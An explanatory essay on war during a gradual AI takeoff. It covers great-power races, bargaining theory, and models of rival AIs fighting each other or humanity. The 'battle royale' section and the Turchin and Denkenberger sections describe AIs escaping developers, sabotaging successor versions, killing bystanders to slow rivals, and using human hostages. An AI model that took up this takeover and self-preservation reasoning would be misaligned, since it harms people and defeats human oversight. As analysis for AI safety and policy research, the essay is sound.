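# Wars between great powers or rival AI systems during a gradual AI takeoff, and the harm to civilians

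## Takeoff speed, rival AIs and why wars start

In research on long-term AI risk, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, which is AI much better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If takeoff lasts hours or days, whoever reaches superintelligence first will probably have no serious competitor. If it lasts years, several states, companies or AI systems may be strong at the same time, and they may fight over who leads. This could be a war between great powers, a campaign of cyberattacks, or a conflict in which AI systems are combatants. Many of the people hurt could be bystanders who were neither fighting nor targeted. No takeoff has happened yet, so most research on it relies on argument, modelling and comparison with earlier arms races.

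### How fast, and how many rivals

The usual terms for takeoff speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the summary by AI Impacts, a research group, his fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Later writers have mostly dropped "moderate" and now usually use "slow" (or "soft", or "gradual") for a takeoff of months to years, which is long enough for rivals to see it happening and respond.

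Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a testable definition of slow takeoff. As AI Impacts records it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes more than twenty years. Even a slow takeoff, by this definition, would involve faster economic growth than the world as a whole has ever seen.

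Not everyone accepts this measure. Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, expects growth to stay near 5% a year until AI kills everybody within seconds, in which case the four-year doubling never comes. This is mostly a competing forecast, and if it is right, there will be no time for a war between rivals. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises a more technical worry. AI could improve steadily while it makes up only a small share of the economy, so that output hardly changes until AI is about to dominate it. A government that watched only GDP would then be taken by surprise, even though watching the models would have given it years of warning. Progress in the models matters more than GDP to whether a war starts, because rivals react to what they can see of each other's AI.

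A takeoff that lasts much longer than the runner-up's delay is likely to produce a multipolar world, in which several states or AI systems hold comparable power. If the runner-up trails by six months, a three-day takeoff is over long before anyone else begins, while a five-year takeoff includes four and a half years when both are in it together. Those years give rivals time to negotiate, copy, steal, build defences or attack.

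Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, doubt that the length of the takeoff is what counts. In their simplest model there are two AIs, and the first tries to disable the second permanently as soon as it can. The first AI can strike once its takeoff and its preparations for attack are over. The second is safe once it has started (after a lag), gone through its own takeoff and prepared a defence. The takeoff time stands on both sides of the comparison and cancels. One AI ends up alone at the top if

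attack time < lag time + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, a lag of 15 days means the defence is ready 5 days before the attack, and both AIs survive. With a lag of 25 days, the defence is ready 5 days too late. Anyone who expects lags of months, but attacks and defences that take days, should therefore expect a single winner. One illustrative set of such guesses, from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, gives a 92% or higher chance of a single winner.

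The cancellation depends on the strong assumptions that both takeoffs take equally long, that neither AI can attack or defend before its takeoff ends, and that the two cannot bargain. In a takeoff of several years, governments and partly developed AI systems would presumably be building defences throughout. The model does show that a slow takeoff does not guarantee a multipolar world, because a long enough lag can still be fatal to the AI that is behind.

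Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would on balance prefer many superintelligences to one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, there is only a 10% chance that a single winner would share them, whereas roughly 10% of a large population could take humanity's side. The exception is that if the AIs fight each other persistently, humanity may end up a "civilian casualty", so whether a multipolar world is good for humanity depends on how likely that is.

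### Whether a modest lead would be enough

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals whatever they do. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues by historical analogy that a project could gain such a lead even in a gradual takeoff. Many people assume this is impossible because other projects will always be close behind and can unite against the leader. But the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. If AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a thirty-year lead would shrink to between 3 years and about 4 months. Leads of that size are common in technology. For example, the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still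 took four years longer to build its first atomic bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain the ability to take over the world, even in a soft takeoff, at 30% or more.

Some months later, Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the original argument had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project that holds 30 secret ideas while its rival discovers 10 a year is three years ahead. If AI helps the rival discover 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader must accumulate secrets ten times as fast, which it cannot do if most of its progress comes from public discoveries that help everyone equally. Kokotajlo concluded that a strong automatic force works against a decisive advantage, to the extent that many projects share in the takeoff.

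After the correction, Kokotajlo still held that a short lead would be enough if somebody managed to keep it, and that one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably be enough. Christiano, whose picture of the future Kokotajlo was disputing, agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, but he did not think the same of a company.

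Nuclear weapons are the other obstacle. In Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview, the guests think AI may improve a first strike on an enemy's nuclear forces, but that near-certain success will remain extremely hard to achieve because nobody can rehearse the strike on the real target. A strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 400 warheads would leave 20. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks it more likely than not that if only one country develops superintelligence, it will gain a decisive advantage. A commenter who had spent some time on the same question put the chance below 10%, largely because nuclear retaliation is hard to undermine.

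### How close the rivals are in late 2026

The easiest gap to measure is between the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also roughly measures the gap between the United States and China, because the strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found in data running to May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had just come third on one independent index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By December 3, Sebastian Raschka had calculated a gap of about three months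 for Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

These figures are less certain than they look. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models*, a reader matched the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models of similar ability and got a lag of five months using one set of models and eight or nine months using another. Leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, which no public benchmark covers.

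The current gap of three months is just below the low end of Kokotajlo's range. It would equal 25 years of industrial progress at a hundred times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, and two and a half years at ten times the pace. So the gap would be decisive only in a very fast takeoff, and only if the leader could keep it while everyone sped up.

Google DeepMind gave two different answers within weeks on whether AI research has begun to speed itself up. In October 2026 it reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). On November 29 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google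 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI does a lot of the work but something else, such as computing power, limits the pace of progress. An outside government would find it hard to tell whether this was so, but would still have to decide how much to fear the laboratory's progress.

### Three kinds of war

"AI war" can mean different things. States may fight over AI, for example by bombing or sabotaging a rival's data centres to keep it from reaching superintelligence, or by trying to seize chip factories. States may also use AI to fight over other things, such as territory or trade, with AI picking targets, flying drones or advising commanders. In an inter-AI war, AI systems fight each other for their own goals, using armies, hacking or economic pressure. This kind of war is most likely to involve misaligned AI, which pursues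 goals its developers did not intend.

These kinds of war can overlap. Both sides in a war over AI would use AI to fight it, and a war fought with AI could become an inter-AI war if the systems running it stopped taking orders. The distinction still matters because each kind has a different remedy. A treaty on data centres might prevent a war over AI, but it would do nothing about a border dispute in which both armies use AI.

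### Why rational parties fight

All three kinds raise the same puzzle. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains when two rational sides cannot reach such an agreement. It leaves aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the harm.

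Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 60%, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any peaceful share above 50 to war, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Both sides therefore do better than war under any deal that gives A between 50 and 70. In Fearon's notation, with the prize scaled to 1, this range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of fighting. The width of the range is the sum of those costs.

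The formula includes only the costs that the two parties themselves feel. A million deaths in a neutral country add nothing to either side's 10, and so don't widen the range, unless somebody in power cares about them. The same is true of losses among a side's own citizens if its leaders are indifferent to them. If the leaders on each side feel only 2 of the 10, the range shrinks to between 58 and 62.

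Private information can eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A still believes it has a 60% chance of winning, but B knows of a secret weapon and puts its own chance at 70%. B now expects 60 from war and will concede no more than 40, while A insists on at least 50. War can also start when the two sides agree about the odds. If A thinks war would cost B 10 and demands 69, but the true cost to B is only 2, B will fight because it will concede no more than 62.

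Fearon's main contribution here is to explain why the two sides often can't fix this by telling each other the truth. Each side gains by exaggerating its strength or resolve, so the other discounts what it hears. In July 1914 German leaders received warnings that Russia would fight for Serbia and dismissed them as bluster. Sometimes a side would like to reveal its strength but would lose it by doing so. Before the war of 1904 Japan had good reasons to rate its chances higher than Russia did, but explaining them would have given away its plan of attack.

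AI probably makes this worse. Delaney points out that satellites can find a data centre and outsiders can estimate its capacity, but it is much harder to tell from a distance what algorithms it is running. The difficulty grows as developers keep their best models in-house for longer. Spying and agreed transparency would help, though Delaney concedes that a country which learned how far ahead its rival was might become more inclined to attack.

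Fearon finds indivisible prizes the least convincing explanation for war. If the prize in the example cannot be split, A gets 0 or 100, and neither lies between 50 and 70. But states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, or draw lots. A lottery that gives A the prize with probability 60% offers the same odds as the war, without the destruction. The parties could also, in principle, divide what superintelligence produces, even if first place in the race to build it may look like a prize that nobody can share. But whoever loses the lottery, or gives up the lead in return for a share of the proceeds, has to trust that the bargain will hold. For this reason, Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is a case of the commitment problem, in which a peaceful deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. Powell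 adds that private information is often a poor explanation for long wars.

Fearon also uses the idea of commitment more broadly, for any bargain that a party would be tempted to break and that no higher authority can enforce. An advantage in striking first creates such a temptation. Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it attacked by surprise, but only 45% if B did. A now wants at least 65 to hold back, while B, who could win 55% of the time by surprise, will leave A no more than 55. Both would still prefer a peace at 60 to a war they started at the same moment, but neither can rely on the other to keep it. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war on its own, since Europe's powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. More plausibly, it narrows the range of bargains both sides would accept, which leaves less room for a mistake. A shift in power over time creates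 a similar temptation, because the side that is about to grow stronger cannot commit itself to keeping the bargain later.

Delaney thinks that advanced AI makes the commitment problem unusually severe. States that break treaties ordinarily lose trade and allies, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be beyond such punishment. Only goodwill would make it keep its earlier promises, so its rivals might prefer to fight while they still can, even if they would happily accept a guaranteed share of the wealth that superintelligence brings. Delaney's remedies include lie detection good enough to confirm a leader's intentions and AI that refuses to help its own country subjugate others, though neither would be easy to verify from abroad.

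The argument holds only if rival governments believe the decisive advantage is coming, and commenters on Delaney's essay doubted that they would. One expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses emerging slowly. The commenter thought foreign governments would therefore respond much as they did when armed forces began to use computers.

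## Two arguments that rival AIs would fight each other

Fearon wrote about states, but AI systems strong enough to fight for themselves would face the same choice between war and a bargain. Two arguments suggest that they would often end up at war. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger expect that several AIs may take off at nearly the same time and fight for control. The "battle royale" argument, from an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (an online discussion site), is that an AI that expects a newer one to replace it may have to strike before it is ready.

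### AI wars, AI-states and hostages

Most people who write about AI catastrophe describe a single AI, because they expect the first superintelligence to outrun all others. Turchin and Denkenberger think that if it doesn't, the AIs will either share the world peacefully or fight until one of them, or a small group, controls it. They could fight a cyberwar, an economic war of attrition or a hot war, and the conflict could change form whenever one side would benefit. A hot war would be the most dangerous for people, and its side effects, such as nuclear fallout, could reach countries that weren't involved.

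Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a slow takeoff makes a destructive war more likely. An AI that is far ahead can disable its rivals with small, precise tools, perhaps without killing anyone, but one whose rivals are nearly as capable has to invest in destructive weapons, as states do.

Time pressure has a similar effect. The first AI to escape its developers would be in immediate danger from them, because they would probably still have its source code and could send a copy to hunt it down. It would also have reason to stop other teams from finishing their AIs. If it had little time and only moderate abilities, it might provoke a nuclear war, release a simple pathogen or spread a computer virus through the world's robots, since wrecking civilisation would stop every other AI project too. On this view, the worst AI for bystanders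 is one that can already cause a catastrophe but isn't yet capable enough to win without one. However, an AI running in data centres needs electricity, spare parts and people to maintain them. Turchin and Denkenberger add the condition that the AI has its own energy source and a safe location, but few early AIs would have either.

In a slow takeoff, an AI could become a military power without escaping, by merging with an existing country. The armed forces might build it, or a government might automate one function after another until AI ran most of them. The result would be an AI-state, in which an AI system largely controls the government and armed forces. Turchin and Denkenberger think AI-states could inherit today's borders and values.

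A rebellious AI has to hide, fight its makers and improve itself all at once, while an AI that cooperates gets its makers' money, hardware and protection. The makers who most want power over the outside world are likely to be military, so the AIs that grow fastest may be the ones with armies. To illustrate the politics, Turchin and Denkenberger cite a 1959 novel by Stanislaw Lem, in which a character imagines a giant strategic computer on each side of the ocean. Each computer first demands to be made bigger. If a parliament stops to debate the money, the other side gets ahead, so parliaments eventually lose control of the decision.

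If AI-states inherit borders, they will probably inherit border disputes too. A war between two of them could start over an island or a strait, and outsiders might never learn whether the humans or the AIs had wanted it.

An AI that is indifferent to human life can also blackmail a rival that cares about people by threatening to release a virus that kills everyone. The threat would be pointless if neither AI cared. Two AIs that both care about people could still fight, because they might disagree about what is good for people, as Christian countries did in the Reformation, or because each might suspect the other of lying about its values. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine them threatening to torture humans to extract concessions, so that human suffering becomes "a currency between two AIs".

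Taking hostages is worthwhile only if the other side is likely to give in. An AI with a firm reputation for ignoring threats would be a poor target, although a rival that doubted the reputation might carry out the threat anyway. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, mentions another defence, called a surrogate goal. Developers would build the AI to treat a threat of something harmless, such as running a simulation of clouds, the same way it treats a threat to what its overseers value. A blackmailer could then win the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody would die if bargaining failed. This works only if the blackmailer knows about the surrogate goal and has no reason to prefer real hostages.

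### Would the AIs arrive a week apart?

These wars require AIs of similar strength, which usually means AIs that arrive close together. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that about 100 teams are trying to build general AI, that all of them are within two years of each other, and that their successes will be spread evenly across that period. The average gap between successes would then be about a week (730 days / 100 = 7.3 days). That may be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive advantage, because it has to test each new version of itself. Several takeoffs would then run at once, even if each was fast.

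The gap depends almost entirely on the assumed number of teams and the period they are spread over. Turchin and Denkenberger also try 1,000 teams over one year, which is ten times as many teams in half the time, and get a gap of about eight hours, twenty times shorter. They concede that most of those teams are not working on general AI, and they counted only around ten main players as of 2017. Ten teams over two years would be 73 days apart on average, and three teams would be about eight months apart.

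The result also depends on the assumption that finishing dates are evenly spread. Making the dates random within the two years changes little, since the first team would have only a 1.5% chance of leading by more than a month. But real projects may bunch in the middle, with a few far ahead and a few far behind. If the dates follow a bell curve spanning the same two years from first to last, the leader will be about seven weeks ahead of the runner-up on average.

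Turchin and Denkenberger expect shorter gaps between AI takeoffs because a team that learns of a rival's takeoff may launch its own AI early, even if it isn't ready. The second AI would then have had less testing.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model, the first AI would have 17 days to prepare a winning attack if the lag were 7 days and the defence took 10 days. If the lag were 7 weeks, it would have 59 days. A one-week lag therefore doesn't guarantee that both AIs survive, but it makes their survival much more likely than a seven-week lag does.

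Seven days and seven weeks are both short compared with a takeoff that lasts years. So the conclusion that rivals will be in takeoff together is more reliable than the estimate behind it, at least if nobody can win a quick war in the first few weeks.

### The battle royale model

An AI can also create a rival by improving itself. If it works on a copy, it has to shut the copy down when the copy fails its tests, and by then the copy may be clever enough to resist. The battle royale argument extends this worry to ordinary software updates. Suppose version A of an AI wants to fill the universe with blue paperclips, and its developers are about to replace it with version B, which wants red ones. B will have fewer bugs and more training data, so A will probably lose if it waits for B. A therefore has a reason to escape, or to sabotage B, before the update.

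The argument assumes that each AI pursues one goal without limit and that these goals are incompatible, so only one AI can win in the end. Its author takes these assumptions from the standard case for AI risk to see what follows, and doesn't necessarily believe them.

Let P be the chance that an AI defeats humanity if it attacks now. P starts low, at perhaps 1%, because the AI is new and its plans are untested. It then grows by a constant factor each year until it reaches 100%. Let N be the number of AIs in the world, which also grows by a constant factor. If each AI is equally likely to win the war that follows humanity's defeat, the chance that a given AI comes out on top is

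P / N.

Where early AIs have an advantage over late ones, a smaller "effective" N takes the place of the real number.

The best time to attack is when this fraction is largest. Suppose P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at 1 and grows by half every year. An immediate attack has a 1% chance of final success. P reaches 100% after about six and a half years, when there are about 15 AIs, so an AI that waits until then has a chance of almost 7%. Waiting longer would only add rivals, so the AI attacks at that point.

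If the growth rates are swapped, so that N doubles every year and P grows by half, the chance of final success falls from 1% to 0.75% after one year and 0.42% after three. The AI's best move is then to attack immediately. This would be true even if its initial chance were one in a hundred thousand, because the starting value doesn't affect whether N or P grows faster. So the AIs that improve most slowly have the strongest reason to attack, even when they are very unlikely to succeed.

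Rivalry also favours hasty plans over careful ones. In the example where waiting is the better choice, suppose the AI has another plan that would be ready in four years but has only a 50% chance of defeating humanity. Only about five AIs would exist by then, so the AI's chance of final success would be 10%, compared with 7% for the plan that is certain to defeat humanity.

An AI could gain time by slowing the arrival of rivals. It might plant viruses at AI companies or arrange accidents for leading developers. It might also get a competing AI to carry out an attack that killed a few hundred or a few thousand people, so that governments would restrict new AI. In the essay's example, an AI that slows its rivals in the third year raises its chance of final success from 1% to 2%. If it doesn't manage this until the sixth year, it already has too many rivals and would have done better to attack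 at the start. The people killed in such an attack would be bystanders, since the AI would be killing them only to influence how others regulate its competitors.

Even if each AI is unlikely to strike early, the chance that at least one does can be high. If 20 AIs each have a 10% chance of striking early and choose independently, the chance that none strikes is 0.9^20, or about 12%. But their choices may well not be independent. Twenty copies of one model in the same position would probably all decide alike, which would raise the chance of no strike to as much as 90% but leave a 10% chance of twenty attacks at once. Different AIs that watch each other could be more dangerous than AIs that choose independently, because one attack might convince the rest that they had to attack too.

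The essay argues that any alliance between the AIs would be unstable, even one meant to last only until they had dealt with humanity. It gives a payoff table for two AIs, in which the numbers show how well one AI does, depending on its own choice and the other's.

| | The other attacks first | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack first** | 20 | 51 |
| **Wait and grow** | 10 | 50 |

Attacking is better whatever the other AI does, so both attack and get 20 each, although both would have got 50 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma only because a surprise attack on a rival that waits is worth 51, one point more than waiting. If it were worth 49, waiting would be the best response to waiting, and an alliance could hold as long as each AI expected the other to keep to it. Which situation two AIs are in depends on how much a surprise attack gains, which nobody knows.

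With more than two AIs, the others may join forces against whichever is about to win, and may help humanity against it. People could benefit by playing the AIs off against each other, but not by threatening something all the AIs need, such as the electricity grid.

The essay's author thinks taking over the world is very hard and early AIs will be quite dumb, and so expects N to grow much faster than P. Under the model, this would lead to many early attacks with little chance of success. The author finds this reassuring because humanity would get plenty of warning and would probably survive, but the failed attacks would still kill people.

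### Merging and trading

The weakest assumption in the battle royale model is that only one goal can win. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser both want as much of the universe as possible, but each would rather have half of it than nothing. If 15 AIs each have a 1 in 15 chance of getting everything, then a guaranteed fifteenth is worth the same to an AI that cares only about the expected number of paperclips. The guaranteed share is worth more once the AI counts what the war would destroy. As in Fearon's puzzle, the AIs would need some special reason to fight instead of dividing the universe between them.

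AIs might also have ways to reach agreement that people lack. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts and guess what the other is hiding. Merging avoids some of this, but managers and staff may not serve the new owners faithfully. Two AIs could avoid much of that problem by building a third AI to serve a combination of their goals. Dai later argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that this will probably let AIs coordinate much more easily, and on a larger scale, than people can.

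Rival AIs could show each other their source code as evidence that they are honest about their goals, but Turchin and Denkenberger point out that source code could be faked. The AIs might avoid this problem by building the joint AI in a place that both can monitor, moving their resources to it a little at a time, and then shutting themselves down. Neither has to trust what the other says about its own code, as long as both can check the joint AI's code. The transfers and the final shutdown are the dangerous moments, because an AI that cheats might gain a lot from a small delay.

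A merger would end the war between the AIs, but it might not help people much. Two AIs that agreed to fill the universe with 70% red paperclips and 30% blue ones would leave no room for humans. The battle royale essay describes a coalition of AIs that share knowledge and destroy any AI that refuses to join, and its author considers this probably the worst outcome for humanity. People would do best if the AIs were peaceful but still divided, or if humans were a party to the deal.

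Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a more general case for compromise in April 2024, in the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Economists' models of war often assume that the parties care nothing for each other, yet they don't predict that war is normal. Barnett sees no reason why AIs with strange goals should be an exception. On this view, AIs could get rich by selling their work, and they would want stable property laws because each of them will eventually be obsolete too. An AI that helped newer systems take property from an older generation would set a precedent for its own treatment.

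If Barnett is right, replacement gives an AI a reason to support the law rather than attack. In the battle royale model, a doomed AI attacks even with a 1% chance of winning because it gets nothing otherwise. If it could retire with something it valued more than a 1% chance of total victory, it would do better not to attack. But an AI that wants the whole universe might have to be offered a great deal to retire peacefully.

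Dai replied that economists have not settled why wars happen, and that many departures from the simplest model predict war. For example, an AI might think it had a 99% chance of beating humanity while humans thought their own chance was 50%. Even if each side would lose 10 by fighting over a prize worth 100, the AI would demand at least 89 and the humans at least 40. Those demands total 129, so no split of the prize could satisfy both. Barnett's case is mostly about AIs and people, but Barnett also worries about wars between AIs, perhaps on the scale of a world war with robot armies. Barnett would blame such a war mainly on the breakdown of institutions that keep the peace, and only partly on misaligned goals.

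### Why the remedies may come too late

The most careful treatment of conflict between AIs comes from researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask what would have to be true for research on AI conflict to be useful. To explain why such conflicts would happen, Clifton starts from Fearon's explanations and adds miscoordination, where all parties could do better in peace but fail to settle on the same peaceful outcome.

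AIs could in principle do much better than states at sharing private information. Suppose an AI would win a war 70% of the time because of a secret weapon. It can't prove its strength without revealing the weapon. Japan had the same problem before its war with Russia. But two AIs could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other and report only the odds. The AIs could then hold a lottery with those odds and commit to the result. To keep a treaty, they could build a successor whose goal was to carry it out.

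Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might fight anyway. First, there may be limits on how well very complex AIs can ever verify each other's private information. The other two reasons apply early in a takeoff with several rivals. An AI that stops to make itself easier to inspect may fall behind. AIs may also be able to start a destructive war before they can design a trustworthy successor or read another AI's inner workings. Until then, they may be little better than people at making peace, and in a slow takeoff that period could last for years.

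Nobody has closed this gap yet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is about how the United States might reassure other countries that it won't use powerful AI to dominate them. The research problems it leaves open include how to make AI systems reliably follow written principles and how countries could verify claims about each other's systems. Unless both are solved, an AI's promise to keep the peace is about as credible as a government's.

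Miscoordination would still be a danger if AIs could make better commitments, and it could become a greater one. Suppose two AIs are dividing a prize of 100. One commits to accepting no less than 60 and the other to accepting no less than 50, before either knows what the other has done. If the commitments are unbreakable, war follows, even though both AIs would have preferred almost any division to war. They could reduce the risk by committing in advance to a second round of bargaining if their first demands clash. Clifton also warns that modest improvements in credibility might lead AIs to make more threats and carry out more of them.

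Training could also make AIs more willing to fight. If developers select whichever AI scores best relative to its opponents, an AI can succeed by harming the others, even if it also does itself some harm. This may produce spiteful AIs, which would find war less bad because they count the other side's losses as gains, and so would prefer fewer deals to fighting. This worry is more specific than general misalignment, and developers could address it by changing how they score AIs in competitive training.

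### From AI against humans to AI against AI

The exchange between Barnett and Dai partly inspired *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, in which Goldstein, one of the two philosophers behind the timing model, explains why bargaining might fail. The paper is about war between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. Its three main causes of war are disagreement about who would win, shifts in power and a lack of shared limits on the fighting. People who cite it as a reason to expect wars between AIs need to show that each cause still applies when both sides are AIs, and the three causes don't apply equally well to that case.

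The argument that the two sides would disagree about who would win applies only partly to rival AIs. Goldstein points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure, that a score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to the chance of winning a war, and that neither side would have a record of earlier wars to go by. These problems remain between two AIs. But Goldstein also relies on differences between AIs and people: they may analyse evidence differently, they decide at different speeds, and many humans may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. These factors would probably cause less disagreement between two AIs with similar training, though the AIs might still bluff.

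Shifts in power are more complicated. AI capabilities grow with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI may speed up its own development. Goldstein concludes that humans would face the commitment problem with an AI that was growing stronger, and that either side might attack first. Some compromises, such as letting an AI improve itself a little or humans keep an off-switch, would themselves shift the balance of power.

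If two rival AIs double in strength at the same time, each has the same chance of winning a war as before. The danger comes when they improve at different times. An AI with a 60% chance of winning today may expect this to drop to 40% when its rival finishes a training run next month, which gives it the same motive for a preventive attack as a declining state. If both AIs improve in frequent jumps, each could be in this position several times a year. But an AI that expects to regain the lead soon has less reason to attack.

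The off-switch argument applies less well to rival AIs. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a game in which humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down before it can act. If the AI expects to gain by fighting, the only equilibrium is one in which the humans pre-empt and the AI fights. Human authorities may well control an AI's power supply and hardware, but a rival AI normally wouldn't, so it would have to attack through whatever defences the other had built.

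Goldstein's third cause matters most for bystanders. Enemies often limit a war without a treaty because some limits are obvious to both, such as stopping at a coastline, not using nuclear weapons, or avoiding each other's cities. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious limits focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, and a focal point makes that confidence possible.

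According to Goldstein, many of the usual focal points would be missing in a war between humans and AI. There may be no AI civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return for the safety of their own. Biological weapons may not affect an AI, and it may not treat nuclear weapons as different from other kinds. Data centres may also be inside human cities, which could make it impossible to attack the AI without killing many people.

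Two AIs would not have this asymmetry. Both would have data centres, chips, power supplies and backup copies, and they could agree not to attack some of these. But the agreement would protect only people who happened to live near something both AIs wanted to keep. The AIs might fight a war they considered limited, in which they strictly protected backups but had no rules against attacking towns. Goldstein's point about data centres in cities still applies, since a missile aimed at one would kill the people living nearby whoever fired it.

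AI-states would be the exception, because each would have cities and a population. If each AI valued its own people, it would have a reason to spare the other's, and the familiar limits on war between states could survive. So it matters whether the AIs that fight still depend on human populations.

Some of Goldstein's remedies would help in both kinds of war. Measuring military capabilities better would reduce disagreement about the odds, and capping the speed of AI progress would reduce sudden shifts in power. Giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, would create a border and might move some targets away from cities. But Goldstein also suggests building AIs with very different designs and giving each a strong national identity, so that they find it harder to unite against humanity. These measures would also make AIs less able to understand one another and more likely to end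 up on opposite sides of a war.

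## The proposal to deter AI races by threatening sabotage

Goldstein's remedies mostly require rivals to cooperate, but a proposal from March 2025 relies on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the United States and China could deter each other from racing to superintelligence because each can sabotage the other's project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both had second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by attacking first.

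### The argument and its odds

A government has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. The rival may gain a decisive strategic advantage if it keeps control, and a misaligned AI endangers every country if it doesn't. Promises of good behaviour don't help much, because the rival can't bind itself to keep them (the commitment problem). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise of peaceful intentions.

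The next premise is that the frightened government can disrupt its rival's AI development. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its progress.

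A country that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing, so it holds back. Its rival faces the same threat and also holds back.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, and divides the argument into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
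- If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as a prediction. The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This outcome is two-thirds as likely as success and is the one most likely to lead to war, although the United States might simply rebuild instead.

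Delaney thinks that whether MAIM would be good depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Somebody who thinks safety is almost impossible without a long pause might accept some missile strikes to get one.

### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their threats clear in advance through an escalation ladder, which is an ordered list of increasingly hostile steps. Theirs has five:

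1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the model or its training data so that it performs worse than its developers expected.
3. Open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, as a last resort against the project itself.
5. Wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

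An attacker that starts with the mildest action gives its rival several chances to stop and learns whether the milder ones are enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes much the same arrangement, which it calls "Threat of Sabotage", as a possible default if countries do nothing to prevent it.

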